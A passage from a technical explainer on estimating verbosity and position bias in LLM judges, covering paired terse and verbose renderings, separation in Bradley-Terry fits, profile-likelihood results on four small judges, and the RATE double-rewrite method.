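*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for comparisons in general. When the contents differ, swapping their order does not separate quality from verbosity. But two renderings of the same content do not differ in quality, so only the verbosity bias remains.

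Each order's win rate should be converted to log-odds before averaging. In the example, the verbose rendering wins 87 percent of the time when it comes first and 75 percent when it comes second. Averaging these rates directly gives 81 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.45 instead of 1.5. The error is small here, but it grows with the position bias. If κ were 2.4, the size of DeepSeek-chat's position bias in the earlier table, the two win rates would be 98 and 29 percent. Their average, 63 percent, would give an estimate of only 0.55 for c.

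Discarding pairs on which the judge contradicts itself causes an error in the other direction. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent, the verbose rendering wins both orders 65.3 percent of the time and the terse rendering wins both 3.2 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the judge picks the same slot twice. Among the consistent pairs, the odds therefore favour the verbose rendering by about 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 3, which the evaluator would have to halve to get c, because each consistent result requires two verdicts in the same direction.

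### How many verdicts the estimate needs

These calculations used exact probabilities, but an evaluator has to estimate them from a finite number of verdicts. With κ known to be zero and n independent within-content verdicts, the standard error of the estimate of c is approximately

1 / √(n p(1 − p)),

where p = σ(c) is the probability that the verbose rendering wins. For c = 1.5, p is 0.818 and p(1 − p) is 0.149. A hundred verdicts therefore give a standard error of 1/√14.9, or 0.26, and a 95 percent interval about 1 wide, for example from 1.0 to 2.0. This is enough to show that the judge has a bias, but not to measure it closely. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 670 verdicts.

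Estimating κ as well adds little to the standard error of c if the position bias is mild. With κ = 0.4 and 50 verdicts in each order, the standard error is 0.27. With κ = 2.4, it doubles to 0.53. The verbose rendering then almost always wins when it is in the favoured slot, so those verdicts provide little information about c. A strong verbosity bias has the same effect. For c = 3 and κ = 0, the terse rendering wins only about 5 of 100 comparisons, and the standard error is 0.47.

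These figures require independent verdicts, and asking a judge about the same two texts 100 times may not provide them. For the judges they ran on their own hardware, Xu and colleagues took whichever letter, A or B, the model scored higher. This calculation is deterministic, so 100 repetitions would produce the same verdict 100 times.

Commercial judges vary more, but often not by much. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13 to 9.7 percent, depending on the judge and the benchmark. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected 50 verdicts on each of 29 questions from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1, where models choose their words partly at random. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from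 the most common one for their question. However, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10, while on one question 56 percent of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Repeating a judgment therefore adds a lot of information about some pairs and none about others.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. If each content receives n verdicts with correlation ρ between them, the variance is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be for independent verdicts. With 10 contents judged 10 times each and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 9.1, so the 100 verdicts are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.26 to 0.78. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of perfectly correlated results counts as one observation, while uncorrelated results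 need no correction.

New contents are usually a better use of the budget than more repetitions. Ayyagari found that the uncertainty in model rankings came mainly from the limited sample of prompts, and re-running the judge does not add prompts. If the judge is deterministic, only new contents add information. For such a judge, a probability of 0.82 means that the verbose rendering wins for about 82 of every 100 contents, since repeated runs on one content always give the same result. The verdicts in the two orders concern the same pair of texts, so it would be prudent to group them by content when calculating the standard error.

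An evaluator can sometimes avoid sampling by recording the judge's probabilities for the letters A and B instead of only the winning letter. These probabilities give the log-odds directly, so one call in each order is enough to calculate c for a given content. The only remaining uncertainty is how much c varies from one content to another. Xu and colleagues recorded these probabilities in one of their tests and found that 43 percent of pairs had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

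### When every verdict goes the same way

Some judges are so consistent that the standard error formula doesn't work. In a preliminary test by Xu and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content.

Suppose the verbose rendering wins all 20 independent comparisons, half of them in each order, and assume that κ is zero. The log-likelihood is 20 ln σ(c), which is −13.9 at c = 0, −0.97 at c = 3, −0.13 at c = 5 and −0.001 at c = 10. It keeps rising towards zero as c increases, so the best-fitting value of c is infinite. The verdicts show that c is positive and set a lower limit on it, since a unanimous result would have less than a 5 percent chance if c were below 1.82. They set no upper limit, because a judge with c = 5 and one with c = 10 would both be very likely to choose the verbose rendering all 20 times.

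Statisticians call this separation. It can occur even when the design matrix has the required rank, because the matrix records which comparisons the judge made, not which answers won. Identification concerns unlimited data. If c is finite, the terse rendering has some chance of winning, so it will eventually win if the verdicts are independent. But a deterministic judge may never choose the terse rendering for a given set of contents.

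Separation is easy to miss. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) fits a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games from a season in which the Philadelphia 76ers had so far lost all 17 of their games. The correct estimate of the team's ability was minus infinity, but the software reported −19.24, relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers would give no evidence of a difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. An evaluator who fitted c to unanimous verdicts could likewise get a large estimate with an enormous standard error and conclude that the judge had no significant bias.

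Position bias can also make the estimates infinite. If the verbose rendering wins every time it comes first but only some of the time when it comes second, c + κ is infinite and c − κ is finite, so the best fit makes both c and κ infinite. If the first-shown answer always wins, κ is infinite and we can't learn anything about c from the within-content verdicts, not even its sign. This may be a particular risk with two renderings of one content, because they have no difference in quality that could outweigh the judge's preference for a position.

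Comparisons between different contents can solve the problem. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) cites Lester Ford's 1957 proof that, in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, all the estimates are finite only if the competitors cannot be divided into two groups so that one group won every game against the other. A single team that has lost every game violates this condition, but one upset win may be enough to satisfy it.

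In the paired design, two upsets can be enough to keep the best-fitting c finite. Suppose κ is zero and the verbose rendering always beats the terse rendering of the same content, but terse A beats verbose B at least once and terse B beats terse A at least once. If c were infinite, terse A could beat verbose B only if A's quality were infinitely far above B's, and then terse B could not have beaten terse A. In the example, the log-odds are 0.5 that verbose B beats terse A and 1 that terse A beats terse B. Adding them cancels the qualities of A and B and leaves c, which is 1.5.

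For a strong bias, this indirect route can also be more precise. If c = 4, 100 direct comparisons of the two renderings give a standard error of 0.75. If each rendering is instead compared 50 times with another answer whose apparent quality is halfway between them, both comparisons have log-odds of 2, and their sum has a standard error of 0.62. For c = 1.5, the direct comparison is more precise, with a standard error of 0.26 against 0.43. Ranking the answers requires comparisons between contents in any case, since within-content verdicts contain no information about θ.

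If no upsets occur, a penalty can still produce a finite estimate. Kosmidis and Firth prove that a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that depends only on the form of the model, always does so when the design matrix has full rank. For within-content verdicts with κ = 0, this penalty is equivalent to adding half a win for each rendering. With 20 wins out of 20, the estimate is then ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7, and with 100 out of 100 it is 5.3. These estimates depend on the penalty and the number of verdicts, so the lower limit on c is safer to report.

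### What the method assumes

The proof assumes that the two renderings have the same quality, that c is the same for every content, and that the effects of quality, verbosity and position add together.

If the renderings differ in quality, the method counts the difference as bias. Suppose each verbose rendering is better than its terse partner by 0.3. The within-content log-odds are 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, and the evaluator will estimate c at 1.8 however many verdicts they collect. The quality could differ because a rewrite accidentally added or dropped a fact, or because the longer wording is easier to understand. No analysis of the verdicts can detect this difference, because allowing the renderings to differ in quality brings back the original invariance. The evaluator has to check the texts themselves.

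A bias that varies by content does less damage, but it changes what the estimate means. Suppose c is 0 for half of the contents and 3 for the other half. The verbose rendering wins 50 percent of the time in the first half and 95 percent in the second, or 73 percent overall. A model with a single c would estimate it at 0.98, although the average of c is 1.5. *Panel Data* (Chamberlain, 1984), a survey of methods for repeated observations, makes the related point that in models with S-shaped curves, the effect for an average individual differs from the average effect across individuals. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out. If c were 1.5 for half of the contents and −1.5 for the other half, each rendering would win half the time and the judge would appear unbiased.

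An evaluator with one verdict per content cannot detect this variation, because a judge with c = 0.98 everywhere and one whose c is either 0 or 3 would produce the same share of verbose wins. Repeated verdicts can distinguish them if the judge is not deterministic. With two independent verdicts per content, the verbose rendering wins both 53 percent of the time if c is constant and 58 percent if it varies. Repetition therefore helps measure how much the bias varies, though it is an inefficient way to estimate the average.

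An evaluator can also give each content its own coefficient, c_k. Each c_k is still identified, because the two renderings have apparent qualities θ_k and θ_k + c_k, which differ by c_k. Each estimate is less precise, though, because it is based on fewer verdicts. With a single c, the terse and verbose rankings always agree, but they can differ when c varies. If A has quality 2 and c = 0.5, while B has quality 1 and c = 2, A wins when both are terse (2 against 1) and B wins when both are verbose (3 against 2.5). An evaluator who lets c vary therefore has to justify treating terse wording as the neutral baseline.

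Additivity means that verbosity adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the opponent. This assumption could easily fail. A judge comparing two answers with identical facts has little except style to judge by, and may give style more weight than it would if one answer contained errors. The within-content estimate would then overstate the bias in ordinary comparisons.

Verdicts between contents provide a check. Compare verbose A with terse B, and verbose B with terse A. In the sum of their log-odds,

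(θ_A − θ_B + c) + (θ_B − θ_A + c) = 2c,

the qualities cancel. The example gives 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and half of that is 1.5, the same as the within-content estimate. If a real judge gave 1.5 within contents and only 0.8 between them, and the gap was too large to be chance, a single additive c would not describe it. The evaluator would probably want to use 0.8 for correcting a ranking, since a ranking consists of comparisons between different contents. Agreement between the two estimates would support additivity, but it would not show that the renderings are equally good, because a real difference in quality between them raises both estimates by the same amount.

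### The method's origins in statistics

Economists and psychologists have long used the same idea, comparing a unit with itself so that its fixed characteristics cancel. Chamberlain's survey gives the example of farms observed over several seasons. A farm with good soil may produce more and also employ more labour, so comparing different farms would mix the effects of labour and soil. Comparing each farm's output in two seasons removes the effect of soil, as long as the soil does not change. In the survey's data on young men's wages, the estimated effect of union bargaining fell by 40 percent once the analysis allowed for fixed differences between the men.

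Chamberlain also notes that measured characteristics that never change cancel along with the unmeasured ones. This is the static-covariate problem again, and a second rendering solves it by making verbosity vary within the unit.

For yes-or-no outcomes, subtracting one observation from the other does not work directly, and statisticians use conditional likelihood instead. Andersen (1970) proved that the approach gives consistent estimates under regularity conditions, meaning that they converge on the true value as the data grow. Chamberlain (1979), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, applied it to data such as repeated observations of individuals and comparisons of siblings. Suppose we observe whether a person works in each of two years, and the log-odds of working are βx + u, where x is a measured circumstance and u is a fixed characteristic of the person. Among people who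 worked in exactly one of the years, the probability that it was the second is

e^(βx₂ + u) / (e^(βx₁ + u) + e^(βx₂ + u)) = σ(β(x₂ − x₁)).

The characteristic u cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate it. A forced choice between two renderings has the same form, with β as the bias coefficient and u as the quality of the content. With employment data, the analyst has to select the people who worked in exactly one year. Forced choices need no such selection because each one produces exactly one winner.

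Conditional likelihood was a response to a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. When every new unit brings its own unknown parameter and only a few observations, errors in estimating those parameters can distort the estimate of the quantity of interest, even with an unlimited number of units. In an example from Chamberlain's survey, each person is observed twice, once at x = 0 and once at x = 1. If β and every u are estimated together by maximum likelihood, the estimate of β converges on 2β, so a true effect of 1.5 would appear to be 3.

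Xu and colleagues describe the unpaired design's failure as closely related to the Neyman-Scott problem but formally distinct from it. In Chamberlain's case, the data determine β, and conditional likelihood recovers it, whereas no estimation method can recover c from unpaired verdicts alone.

The paired design solves the identification problem and largely avoids the Neyman-Scott problem. Within-content verdicts do not depend on θ, so adding contents cannot distort an estimate based on them. A model that also uses comparisons between contents has to estimate a quality for each content. When every rendering is compared with every other in both orders, as in Xu and colleagues' pools, each quality is estimated from many verdicts. Each rendering appears in 58 comparisons when there are 15 contents and in 158 when there are 40. If each content has only a few comparisons with others, it is safer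 to estimate c from the within-content verdicts alone.

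## The paired design tested on real judges

The proof that two renderings determine c assumes unlimited verdicts. Xu and colleagues tested how much a realistic number of verdicts reveals by running the paired design on four language models, with the same statements about the Moon as in their fifteen-judge test.

### The experiment

Each content is a list of six of these statements, and its quality is again the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. The terse rendering contains only the statements, and the verbose rendering adds an elaboration clause to each, so the two have the same quality.

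The judges were four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 are general-purpose models, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B are programming models. Each judge was prompted to pick the "more accurate and complete" of two overviews of the Moon and to reply with only the letter A or B.

In the main study, each judge evaluated six pools of 15 contents, with each content rendered twice. The judge saw every pair of the 30 renderings in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per pool and 20,880 across all 24 pools. To see how the evidence grows with pool size, the researchers gave each judge three more pools of 8 contents, three of 25 and three of 40. These pools produced another 108,120 comparisons.

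Xu and colleagues then analysed the same verdicts in two ways. The unpaired analysis gives every rendering its own quality parameter, as if the terse and verbose versions of a content were unrelated answers. The paired analysis gives the two versions one shared parameter, so a pool of 15 contents has 15 quality parameters instead of 30. Because the data are identical, any extra information about c in the paired analysis comes from assuming that the two versions are equally good.

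### Measuring the evidence about c

The researchers measured the evidence about c with a profile likelihood. *Driving the Model to Its Limit*, a paper on simplifying complex models, describes this procedure as a scan along one parameter that re-optimises all the others at each step. Xu and colleagues scanned nine values of c, from 1 below the estimate to 1 above it, and recorded the best log-likelihood the model reached at each. A range of 0 nats across these log-likelihoods means all nine values fit the verdicts equally well.

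Re-estimating the qualities θ at each step is essential, because otherwise the verdicts can appear to strongly favour one value of c when they don't. In the earlier example, terse A has quality 2, verbose B has quality 1, and c = 1.5. The log-odds that B wins are 0.5, so B should win about 62 of 100 independent comparisons. If c is lowered to 0.5 with the qualities fixed, the log-odds fall to −0.5, the model predicts only 38 wins for B, and the fit worsens by 12 nats. If the analyst then re-estimates the qualities, B's quality rises from 1 to 2, the log-odds return to 0.5, and the loss disappears.

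The 12 nats came entirely from the qualities the analyst held fixed, because the method returns whatever value of c those qualities assume. If the analyst had fixed them at 2 for A and 2.5 for B, the values that fit when c = 0, the method would have produced an equally convincing peak at c = 0.

Xu and colleagues made this mistake themselves in an earlier test, when they varied c without re-estimating θ. In an earlier version of their paper, they also argued that comparing terse answers with verbose ones was enough to identify c, but the invariance proof shows that it isn't.

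### The results

With θ re-estimated at each step, the two analyses gave these ranges:

| Contents | Renderings | Comparisons per pool | Range, unpaired (nats) | Range, paired (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 240 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 30 | 870 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 50 | 2,450 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 80 | 6,320 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

From the smallest pools to the largest, the number of comparisons grew 26-fold and the paired range grew 16-fold, while the unpaired range stayed at zero. Even in the smallest pools, the paired range was 10.8 nats, which means that the best of the nine values of c makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst.

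*An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function*, which applies the same tool to models of the heart, calls a parameter structurally non-identifiable if its profile is completely flat, as the profile of c is in the unpaired analysis. If the profile is flat on only one side, the paper calls the parameter practically non-identifiable and notes that more data might solve the problem. A judge that chose the verbose rendering every time would produce a profile that is flat on only one side.

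The ranges also show roughly how precisely the paired verdicts determine c. A standard 95 percent confidence interval contains every value whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 nats of the best. If the profile is roughly parabolic, a range of 10.8 nats implies an interval of about ±0.42 around the estimate. The interval narrows to ±0.25 with 15 contents, ±0.16 with 25 and ±0.11 with 40, whereas the unpaired analysis gives an infinitely wide interval.

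These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every verdict as independent. Any quirk in a rendering's wording affects every comparison that uses that rendering. Liu and colleagues simulated judgments that were correlated within each prompt and found that nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 83 to 84 percent of the time when the calculation ignored the correlation. The dependence in the Moon pools has a different structure, so the error here could be larger or smaller.

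Nearly all of the evidence comes from comparisons between different contents. A pool of 40 contents has only 80 comparisons between two versions of the same content (40 pairs in two orders). For a judge with c = 1.5, these would contribute about 7 nats if they were independent, a small fraction of the 172.7 nats. The rest comes from comparing how the terse and verbose versions of each content do against the other 78 renderings. The estimate therefore mostly measures how verbosity affects choices between different contents. An evaluator needs this effect to correct a ranking, but measuring it this way assumes that quality and verbosity have additive effects.

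### The remaining influence of the prior

The paired analysis can estimate c by maximum likelihood, without a prior. If an evaluator keeps the ridge penalty on the qualities, (λ/2) Σ θ², it also affects the estimate of c. Xu and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 5 and found that the estimates of c deviated from the prior-free one by 0.09 at the weakest setting, 0.30 at an intermediate one and 0.66 at the strongest. If the true bias c were 1.5, a deviation of 0.66 would be 44 percent of it.

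A penalty on θ also changes the estimate of c. Suppose verbose renderings compete against terse renderings of other contents, and the verbose one is better by 2 in half of the comparisons and worse by 2 in the other half. With c = 1.5, the log-odds that it wins are 3.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second, so it wins 97 percent of the first half and 38 percent of the second, or 67 percent overall. If a very strong penalty forced all the qualities to zero, c alone would have to account for the 67 percent, and its estimate would be 0.73, less than half its true value.

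Liu and colleagues explain that averaging over one predictor in a logistic model can change the coefficient of another, even if the two are independent. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility.

The same effect probably explains why Llama's estimate moved more than DeepSeek-Coder's, since Llama responds more to quality. In the fifteen-judge test, DeepSeek-Coder could barely tell good answers from bad ones, so its verdicts imply only small quality differences and the penalty has little to shrink. If the gaps in the example were 0.2 instead of 2, forcing the qualities to zero would lower the estimate only from 1.5 to 1.49.

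The prior is less of a problem here than in the unpaired design, where it determines the estimate of c even with unlimited data. In the paired design, each content is compared more times as the pool grows while its penalty stays the same, so the prior's influence should fade. Under the strongest setting, λ = 5, about two-thirds of contents would have qualities within 0.45 of the average, which is hard to justify for lists that range from entirely true to entirely false. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the prior-free estimate whenever it is finite.

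### Limits of the experiment

The paired experiment shows that verdicts can determine c, but Xu and colleagues do not test whether correcting a ranking with the paired estimate makes it more accurate. The improvements in top-k recall that they report come from the prior-based correction in ordinary, unpaired pools.

The paired pools could not easily have answered that question. Every content appears once in terse form and once in verbose form, so the average apparent quality of its two renderings is θ + c/2. Because the bias raises every average by the same amount, an evaluator could rank the contents correctly by these averages without knowing c. Verbosity and quality are also exactly uncorrelated in these pools, which is when the prior-based correction works well.

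A more demanding test would estimate c from paired contents, then use it to correct the judge's scores on a separate set where each answer has one rendering and the verbose answers are better on average. In the earlier example of such a set, the prior-based estimate of c was 2.27, but the true value was 1.5. A paired estimate close to 1.5 should produce a better ranking if the judge's bias is the same in both sets.

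The large ranges also do not confirm that the two renderings are equally good. The paired analysis assumes equal quality, and a constant difference in quality would leave the profile just as sharp. The verdicts can test only the weaker claim that the gap between the two renderings is the same for every content. The unpaired analysis allows this gap to vary, which gives it 14 more free parameters in a pool of 15 contents. With independent verdicts and a constant gap, the extra parameters would improve the fit by about 7 nats through chance alone. A much larger improvement would mean that the bias, or the difference in quality, varies between contents.

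The evidence that the renderings are equal in quality therefore has to come from how the researchers built them. Their method keeps the number of true and false statements constant, which is a clear and checkable standard but may miss some differences. For example, adding an authoritative clause to a false statement arguably makes an answer more misleading without changing the count.

The materials were also narrow. All the paired contents concerned the Moon, and the second topic, Python and algorithms, appeared only in an unpaired test. The 40 contents in a pool each used six statements from a bank of only 24, so each statement appears about ten times, which limits how varied the contents are. The elaborations followed a template, and each answer had either a clause after every statement or none. A judge might respond differently to the less regular wordiness of ordinary chatbot answers,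 or to an answer with only one or two unnecessary sentences.

Finally, the four judges are much weaker than the models that many evaluators now use. In the fifteen-judge test, the more capable models showed little verbosity bias, although that result relied on the prior. Norman and colleagues also found almost no association between length and verdict on MT-bench, where the largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated answer in the equal-content test by Xu and colleagues, so a negligible association on a benchmark does not rule out a strong bias when the content is the same.

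A paired test of a highly capable judge might also need different contents. If the judge almost always chooses the list with more true statements, comparisons between lists of different quality reveal little about c, so most of the evidence would have to come from lists of equal quality. The Moon pools contain many of these, because a list of six statements can have only seven levels of quality. Answers to ordinary questions are rarely exactly equal in quality, so an evaluator would depend more on comparing two renderings of the same answer.

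## Producing two renderings that differ only in verbosity

An evaluator cannot tell from a judge's verdicts whether two renderings are equally good, so the evaluator has to make sure they are when making the pair. The evaluator can add fixed wording to fixed statements, have a language model lengthen or shorten an existing answer, or search a large set of ordinary answers for a short one and a long one with the same content. Fixed wording gives the most control over content, while searching ordinary answers gives the most natural text.

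### Fixed clauses, elaboration and padding

In the Moon overviews, Xu and colleagues kept every statement and only added clauses to it, so no content could be lost and no rewriter could tidy the grammar or change the order. The added clauses could still introduce differences other than verbosity.

An invented example shows two ways to lengthen a statement:

| Rendering | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
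| Terse | The Moon has almost no atmosphere. | 6 |
| Elaboration | The Moon has almost no atmosphere, which is a fundamental consideration in any serious account of its nature. | 18 |
| Padding | The Moon has almost no atmosphere. In other words, there is almost no atmosphere on the Moon itself. | 18 |

Neither long version adds a fact about the Moon, and both are the same length, but a judge may reward one and penalise the other, as GPT-4o-mini did. If x were a word count, both versions would have the same x, and a single c would average the reward with the penalty. Xu and colleagues therefore recorded whether an answer had elaboration, not how long it was. An evaluator who wants to study both elaboration and padding can make all three renderings and give each effect its own coefficient. If these are 1.5 and −0.5, the log-odds that the elaborated version beats the padded one should be 2,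 and the evaluator can test the model by having the judge compare the two directly.

It is hard to write elaboration that adds no content. "As the Apollo missions confirmed" would add a fact, and "as scientists agree" would add a claim about consensus. Even the clause in the table asserts that the fact is important. An authoritative-sounding clause may also sway a judge through its tone rather than its length. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different research group, treats verbosity, citations and claims of consensus as separate influences on a judge. A coefficient estimated from authoritative clauses may combine several of these influences.

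### Asking a model to lengthen an answer

Evaluators usually have a language model rewrite the answers, because most answers are not lists of interchangeable statements. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions, then expanded each answer. The expansions were meant to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. The average length rose from 64 words to 178.

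Despite these averages, the "expansion" was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. The study therefore scored each verdict by the answers' measured lengths, not their intended labels. Under the intended labels, a judge that always chose the longer answer would have seemed to choose the verbose one 34 times and the terse one 16 times. Its bias score, the difference between the two shares, would have been 0.36 instead of 1. The study's original analysis confused length with the answer's slot, which distorted its verbosity figures.

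Relabelling the 16 pairs corrects x but does not explain why the rewrites came out shorter. If Gemini dropped a point, the longer answer is also more complete, and a judge may be right to prefer it. Discarding such pairs or writing them again would be safer. The instruction to add detail is also a problem, because added detail usually means added facts. A model that adds detail to a coding answer might explain what the program does with an empty list, which is new content.

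Smaller edits leave less room for this. Xu, Li and colleagues had a model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to an answer, and also made a terser version. One of their examples asks where a man is if he lies on moss and looks up at trees. The original answer has 28 words, the verbose version 44 and the terse version 19. All three give the same reasoning and choose "forest".

Even these versions differ slightly in content. The terse version drops "typically" from the original's claim that moss and trees are "typically found in a forest", which makes the claim stronger. The verbose version calls forest the "most appropriate answer", which is more cautious than calling it the answer. Shortening tends to remove qualifications, so a judge that rewards caution could score the longer version higher for that reason.

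It also matters who wrote the original. If a person wrote it and a model lengthened it, only the verbose rendering is in the model's style, and a judge that prefers this style will appear to prefer verbosity. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini wrote both versions, so a preference for Gemini's style would cancel out if it applied equally to both.

### Matching answers that a model wrote naturally

Rewriting is unnecessary if a model has already produced a short and a long answer with the same content. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried both rewriting answers and using existing ones. They tested whether models solve more problems when their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write before an answer, is longer. Their study was not about judges, but they also had to separate length from content.

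For the natural pairs, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem from each of 25 models, then paired a short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. They masked the numbers and used a language model to judge whether the plans matched. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program first checked that both solutions performed the same kinds of operations in the same order of dependence.

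Among unmatched solutions, longer reasoning went with more errors (a correlation of −0.25 for one version of Qwen3-4B), largely because models write more when they struggle. Once the plans matched, the difference almost disappeared. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the longer solution was right 0.5 percentage points less often for 13 independently trained reasoning models and 1.9 points more often for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs).

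Two solutions can follow the same plan and still differ in content. Wang and Reid had a model label what the extra text in each longer solution did, without knowing which solution was correct. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer solution won than when it lost. Checking the work was more common in the wins, especially for the DeepSeek models. A check adds content that the shorter solution lacks, so a judge would have good reason to prefer the longer one. To measure verbosity bias, an evaluator would need pairs of answers that make the same statements, and few pairs of natural answers are likely to do so.

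For the controlled rewrites, Wang and Reid had a model write concise and verbose versions of the same solution. They then masked the numbers in a version, gave it to the model under test, and asked for the answer. Verbose versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points when a language model did the content check, though the effect varied widely and was sometimes negative.

The two methods measure slightly different things, because a model wrote its own solution in the natural pairs but was given one to read in the rewritten pairs. The rewrites also differed from the models' usual output. In a pilot test, all 335 verbose rewrites failed a check of whether the model would have produced their opening token (a word or part of a word). Judges may also react differently to artificial and natural wordiness.

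The choice of rewriter also mattered. On GSM8K, OLMo-2-7B gained 0.6 points from its own verbose rewrites and 4.1 points from Qwen3-32B's. Qwen's rewrites were generally longer, so Wang and Reid could not attribute the whole difference to better prose. An estimate of c also depends on the rewriter and its instructions, so an evaluator should report both.

In a further test by Wang and Reid, the kind of text added to terse solutions mattered much more than the amount. They padded solutions of about 19 words to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning, which changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. Verbose solutions of about 139 words, which spelled out the reasoning, beat the padded ones by 2 to 25 points.

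### Off-target changes

A rewriter told to change only the length may also correct typos, adopt a more formal tone, add a fact or turn a paragraph into a list. The estimate of c then includes the effects of these off-target changes. Formatting changes are especially risky. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs with equal content, it chose the version formatted in markdown (with headings, bullet points or bold type) every time. If a rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer, a judge with no verbosity bias could appear to have a large one.

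Suppose that c = 1.5 and that correcting an answer's typos raises its log-odds of winning by 0.4. If the evaluator starts with a terse answer and the rewriter both lengthens and corrects it, the log-odds that the verbose version wins are 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the evaluator starts with a verbose answer, the rewriter corrects the terse version instead, and the verbose version's log-odds are 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. An equal mixture of both kinds of pair averages 1.5, the correct value, but only if terse and verbose originals have equally many typos. If only the terse originals have typos, the two values are 1.9 and 1.5, and the average is 1.7.

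### RATE: comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) removes some of these errors by rewriting every answer twice. It studies reward models, which give answers numerical scores and are usually used to train another model. The method, whose name is short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures how much an attribute such as length or sentiment changes the score.

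Let R(y) be the score of answer y. Let L(y) be the rewriter's longer version of y and S(y) its shorter version. For a terse original, RATE calculates

R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))).

It lengthens the answer, shortens the result again, and compares the two rewrites. For a verbose original, it shortens first:

R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)).

The average over all originals is the estimated effect of length. Neither formula uses the original's score, because the original is the only version the rewriter has not altered.

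For example, suppose that a terse answer with typos scores 2.0, that verbosity adds 1.0 to any answer's score, and that the rewriter always corrects the typos, which adds 0.5:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Terse original, with typos | 2.0 |
| Lengthened version, typos corrected | 3.5 |
| Lengthened version shortened again, typos still corrected | 2.5 |

Comparing the lengthened version with the original gives 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5, which overstates the effect of verbosity by 50%. RATE gives the correct value, 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0.

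Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review, with scrambled words such as "wsa", originally scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. With a single rewrite, beginning with a vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points, whereas RATE gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, adding more typos moved the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

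The same approach works for an LLM judge. The evaluator shows the judge the lengthened version and the version made by shortening it again, but never the original. The paired design then treats these two versions as renderings of the same content. The extra rewriting is inexpensive. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### What RATE assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the off-target features of a rewrite, such as its grammar, follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is lengthening or shortening. The second is additivity, which means that the score is the sum of two parts. One part depends on length and on features the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and the other depends on the off-target features.

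Write the score of a long version as r₁ + e and that of a short version as r₀ + e′, where e and e′ are the contributions of the off-target features. RATE's comparison is then

(r₁ + e) − (r₀ + e′) = (r₁ − r₀) + (e − e′).

Additivity allows this separation. If e and e′ have the same distribution, their average difference is zero, which leaves r₁ − r₀, the effect of length. The rewriter does not have to make the same change every time.

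The assumption about direction is hard to satisfy for length, because a rewriter has room to add new material when it lengthens an answer but not when it shortens one. Suppose the rewriter adds a helpful example whenever it lengthens an answer, which raises the score by 0.4, and removes the example when it shortens the answer again. If the original scores 2.0 and verbosity adds 1.0, the long version scores 3.4 and the final short version scores 2.0. RATE then estimates the effect of verbosity at 1.4 instead of 1.0. The error would cancel only if the example stayed in the final short version.

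In this case, rewriting twice can even make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a verbose original scores 3.0 and contains no such example. Shortening it lowers the score to 2.0, so a single rewrite correctly estimates the effect at 1.0. RATE then lengthens the short version, which adds the example and raises the score to 3.4, so it again estimates the effect at 1.4.

Errors can also build up from one rewrite to the next. Suppose an answer's typos lower its score by 1 point and each rewrite removes half of them. The penalty is then 0.5 after one rewrite and 0.25 after two. RATE will underestimate the effect of verbosity by 0.25 for terse originals, because the short version has been rewritten twice and the long version only once. It will overestimate the effect by 0.25 for verbose originals, where the reverse is true. These errors cancel only if the sample has equal numbers of terse and verbose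 originals.

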